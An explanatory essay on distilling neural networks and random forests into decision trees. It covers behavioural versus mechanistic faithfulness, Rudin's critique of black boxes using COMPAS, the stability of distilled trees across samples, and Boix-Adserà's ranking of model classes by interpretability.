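Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses a network's activations to find candidate clauses, but then picks the tree whose outputs best match the network's. Such a tree can give the same outputs as the network (behavioural faithfulness) without computing them in the same way (mechanistic faithfulness).

### Two mechanisms, one tree

In the four-neuron network for the switch rule, exactly one neuron is active on any binary input. A and B cover the cases where the answer is 1, and C and D cover the cases where it is 0. The network can therefore produce its output in either of two ways:

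output = A + B

output = 1 − C − D

Both versions have the same activations and give the same answer on every binary input, so the algorithm extracts the same seven-node tree from each. But on the input (1, 1, 0), switching off A changes the A + B version's output from 1 to 0 and doesn't change the other version's output. The tree's order of tests doesn't describe either version, because both compute all four cases at once.

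The versions can also disagree on inputs that aren't binary, even if they agree on binary ones. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all four activations are 0, so A + B gives 0 and 1 − C − D gives 1.

A tree can even match a network's outputs by testing inputs that the network doesn't use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses a similar problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

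The same thing can happen with the switch rule. Suppose that x4 equals x1 on 99% of the inputs from D, and that x2 and x3 are independent coin tosses. A tree that tests x4 instead of x1 is wrong only when x4 differs from x1 and x2 differs from x3, which is 0.5% of the time, so it passes if the permitted error is 1%.

Boix-Adserà's algorithm would avoid this mistake on the four-neuron network. It runs its probes on uniform inputs, where x4 is unrelated to x1, so the clause "x4" fails and the algorithm never considers "x4 and x2". But many networks carry copies of their input bits in their activations. In those networks "x4" would pass, and the algorithm would have to distinguish the two trees by a half-percentage-point difference in agreement. Queries can also expose the mistake, because flipping x4 alone never changes the network's output.

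### How much fits in a readable tree?

Rudin cites the common estimate that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. A balanced tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, but one of depth 10 has 1,024. Keeping a tree readable can therefore mean stopping its growth before it matches the source model.

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) distils a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, into a single tree. The forest diagnosed severe depression from an 88-question survey, using data from 836 people. The single tree uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the forest 90% of the time. A statistical test showed that the forest's predictions still varied within the tree's leaves by more than chance, so the tree lost some of what the forest had learned, and a deeper one would have kept more of it.

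Whether 90% agreement is good enough depends on how the tree is used. A clinic could replace the forest with the tree, which would show exactly how it reached each diagnosis. If the clinic kept the forest and used the tree to explain it, the tree's diagnosis would differ from the forest's for one patient in ten. Rudin argues that nobody can trust explanations that are wrong that often. Running both models would identify the patients on whom they disagree, but it wouldn't show whether the forest reached its diagnoses in the same way as the tree for the other 90%.

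Rudin also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. A tree that matches a network on every input does make the network unnecessary for prediction, but it may still misdescribe the network's mechanism, as the two versions of the switch network show.

Small trees can also mislead readers because, as *No silver bullet* points out, the explanations people read off interpretable models may contain any number of redundant conditions. For example, the six-leaf tree for the switch rule, which tests x2 first, has a path "x2 = 1, x1 = 0, x3 = 1" that ends in the answer 1. The value of x2 is irrelevant because x1 = 0 and x3 = 1 already guarantee that answer. For a tree, an algorithm can quickly remove redundant conditions by trying to drop each one and checking whether the rest still guarantee the answer. The resulting explanation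 has no redundant conditions, but it may not be the shortest possible one, which is NP-hard to find.

### New samples, different trees

Distilling the same source model again with new samples may produce a different tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a random forest on each of two medical datasets, then distilled each forest 100 times into trees of depth 3, using 1,000 new samples each time. They counted two trees as the same if both tested the same features in the same places.

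The most common tree for each dataset appeared in 44% of the runs on data about breast lumps from mammograms, but in only 11% of the runs on data about cell nuclei from breast tissue. The trees for the second dataset mostly used the radius, perimeter and area of the nuclei. These measure nearly the same thing, so replacing one with another probably made little difference to the fit.

Their remedy is to keep generating samples until the best tree is clearly ahead of the others. Let Δ be the difference between two trees' average losses, and σ² the variance of that difference on a single input. For a new sample to reverse their order less than 5% of the time, the number of samples n must satisfy

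n > 2 · 1.64² · σ²/Δ²

The factor of 2 is there because both the old sample and the new one are noisy. Suppose two trees disagree on 10% of inputs and their error rates differ by one percentage point. Then σ² is about 0.1 and n has to be about 5,400. If the error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, n has to be about 540,000.

The full method adds up the chances of a reversal over all the rival trees and draws more samples if the total is too high, up to a limit of 100,000. With it, the most common tree appeared in 100% of runs on the mammogram data and 94% on the cell data. Deeper trees are harder to stabilise because there are more possible trees and the closest rivals are more alike. In one simulation from *Approximation Trees*, some nodes of a five-level tree needed about a million samples.

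Sometimes no number of samples can settle which of two trees to choose. A tree for x1 XOR x2 can test either bit first, and both versions have four leaves and make no mistakes. Activations may not help either, because a network that represents the four leaf clauses also represents both x1 and x2, each of which is the sum of two of those clauses.

A tree that is selected every time doesn't necessarily reflect the source model's mechanism, because it may simply fit the outputs best. These experiments also kept the source model fixed. Retraining it on new data could change the tree again, and Zhou and colleagues note that only more training data can reduce that variation.

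### Methods that work on any model

The stabilising methods use only outputs, so they work on any model, including random forests and neural networks. Boix-Adserà's method needs a representation map in which weighted sums give the tree's clauses, and nobody can tell in advance whether a particular network has one. The probes also don't carry over between networks. In the four-neuron network, the clause "x1" is A + C, but in a copy with B and C swapped, the same weights would give A + B, which is the network's output. The distiller therefore has to fit every probe again after retraining.

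Methods that use only outputs can need far more runs of the source model. The depression study allowed up to 500,000 samples for each split, and a five-level tree can have 31 splits, so building one could take up to 15.5 million queries. That may be practical for someone who runs the model on their own computer, but it would be expensive for someone who pays for each query.

### Ranking models by what they can become

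Boix-Adserà ranks model class A as at least as interpretable as class B if an algorithm can distil every model in A into a model in B in polynomial time. The reasoning is that anyone who has a model from A but would prefer one from B can quickly convert it.

This ranking is transitive. If converting A into B adds an error of at most 0.5%, and converting B into C adds at most 0.5%, then converting A into C adds at most 1%.

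Juntas are at least as interpretable as trees, because an algorithm can convert any junta into a tree. A junta on k bits comes with a truth table of 2^k rows. The algorithm writes a tree that tests the k bits in order and copies each row of the table to a leaf. Boix-Adserà titles this result as if conversion worked in both directions, but proves only this one. The other direction fails because even a small tree can test too many bits for anyone to write out its truth table.

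The ranking doesn't always match what people find readable. An AND of ten bits takes 1,024 rows to write as a truth table but only 11 leaves as a decision tree. Most people would prefer the tree, even though juntas as a class rank at least as high as trees.

An algorithm can distil networks with the linear representation property into trees, so the definition makes these networks at least as interpretable as trees, even if they have a million weights. Conversely, a network with one neuron per path can compute any tree, so the two classes rank equally. By the same reasoning, a compressed text file is as readable as the text, because a program can quickly unpack it. The definition measures what someone can learn with the right algorithm, but a person looking at the weights would still understand nothing.

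Strictly, the result for these networks covers only shallow trees. The ranking requires an algorithm that works for every distribution of inputs, and Boix-Adserà's algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on deep trees only when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

Boix-Adserà calls the ranking very preliminary and gives two caveats. Some pairs of classes can't be distilled in either direction, yet people may still find one of the two easier to understand. The ranking also stops being transitive under agnostic distillation, where the result need only be the best available in the target class. Suppose class B contains only the constant 0, while class C contains the constant 0 and the switch rule. Distilling a switch network directly into C gives a perfect copy, but distilling it into B and then into C gives the constant 0, which is wrong half the time on uniform inputs.

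### Why not train a readable model in the first place?

Rudin mainly recommends avoiding black boxes when the stakes are high. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin it predicts no better than three rules about age, sex and past offences. One of the rules predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules need no separate explanation, and a judge can see what they leave out.

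Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* why simple models often do well. When outcomes are partly random, as with future arrests, many models predict about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Rudin found this while predicting manhole fires in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let engineers spot problems in the data. But Rudin accepts that the argument is weaker when the input fully determines the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph, and that neural networks dominate vision and language.

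*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems are too complex for models of this kind. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if the doctors can't follow how it works. This may justify using a black box, but it doesn't support distilling one into a small tree. If a network is right on 95% of inputs and a tree disagrees with it on 2%, the tree is right on at least 93%. An accurate network can therefore be distilled faithfully into a readable model only where an accurate, readable model exists, and the remaining question is how best to find it.

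Boix-Adserà argues for "learn first, distill later" because extraction takes little computation compared with training. But the whole process doesn't necessarily take less computation than learning a readable model directly. For juntas, Boix-Adserà notes that training a network takes about as long as the conjectured minimum for any learning method, so extraction adds to the time a direct learner would also need. The saving is clearest when someone has already trained the network for another purpose. Direct methods have also improved, and Rudin reports that they can now find accurate, sparse trees "within seconds or minutes", even for large datasets.

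A trained network may still help when a readable model is hard to train. Suh and Jha argue this for logic networks, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through each layer. Learning from the source network's probabilities gives the last layer a richer signal to pass back, though the benefit varied across datasets.

### Who can read the internals?

Anyone can read the internals of a network whose weights are published, but only the developer and the people it gives access to can read those of a closed model. Boix-Adserà imagines large institutions training models at great expense and smaller groups distilling them with far fewer resources. To use the decision-tree method, those smaller groups would need access to the model's activations as well as its outputs.

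ProPublica could not even query COMPAS. Its data covered the criminal histories and COMPAS scores of past defendants in Broward County, Florida. With queries, it could have varied only a defendant's age and seen whether the score changed. Rudin doubts that companies will give up this secrecy voluntarily, because a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple public rule instead. She sees policy as the only solution.

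A developer could extract a tree and publish it without releasing the weights. Outsiders could then query the model to check how often the tree agrees with it. They would have to trust the developer about the mechanism, since two different mechanisms, A + B and 1 − C − D, give the same answer to every binary query.
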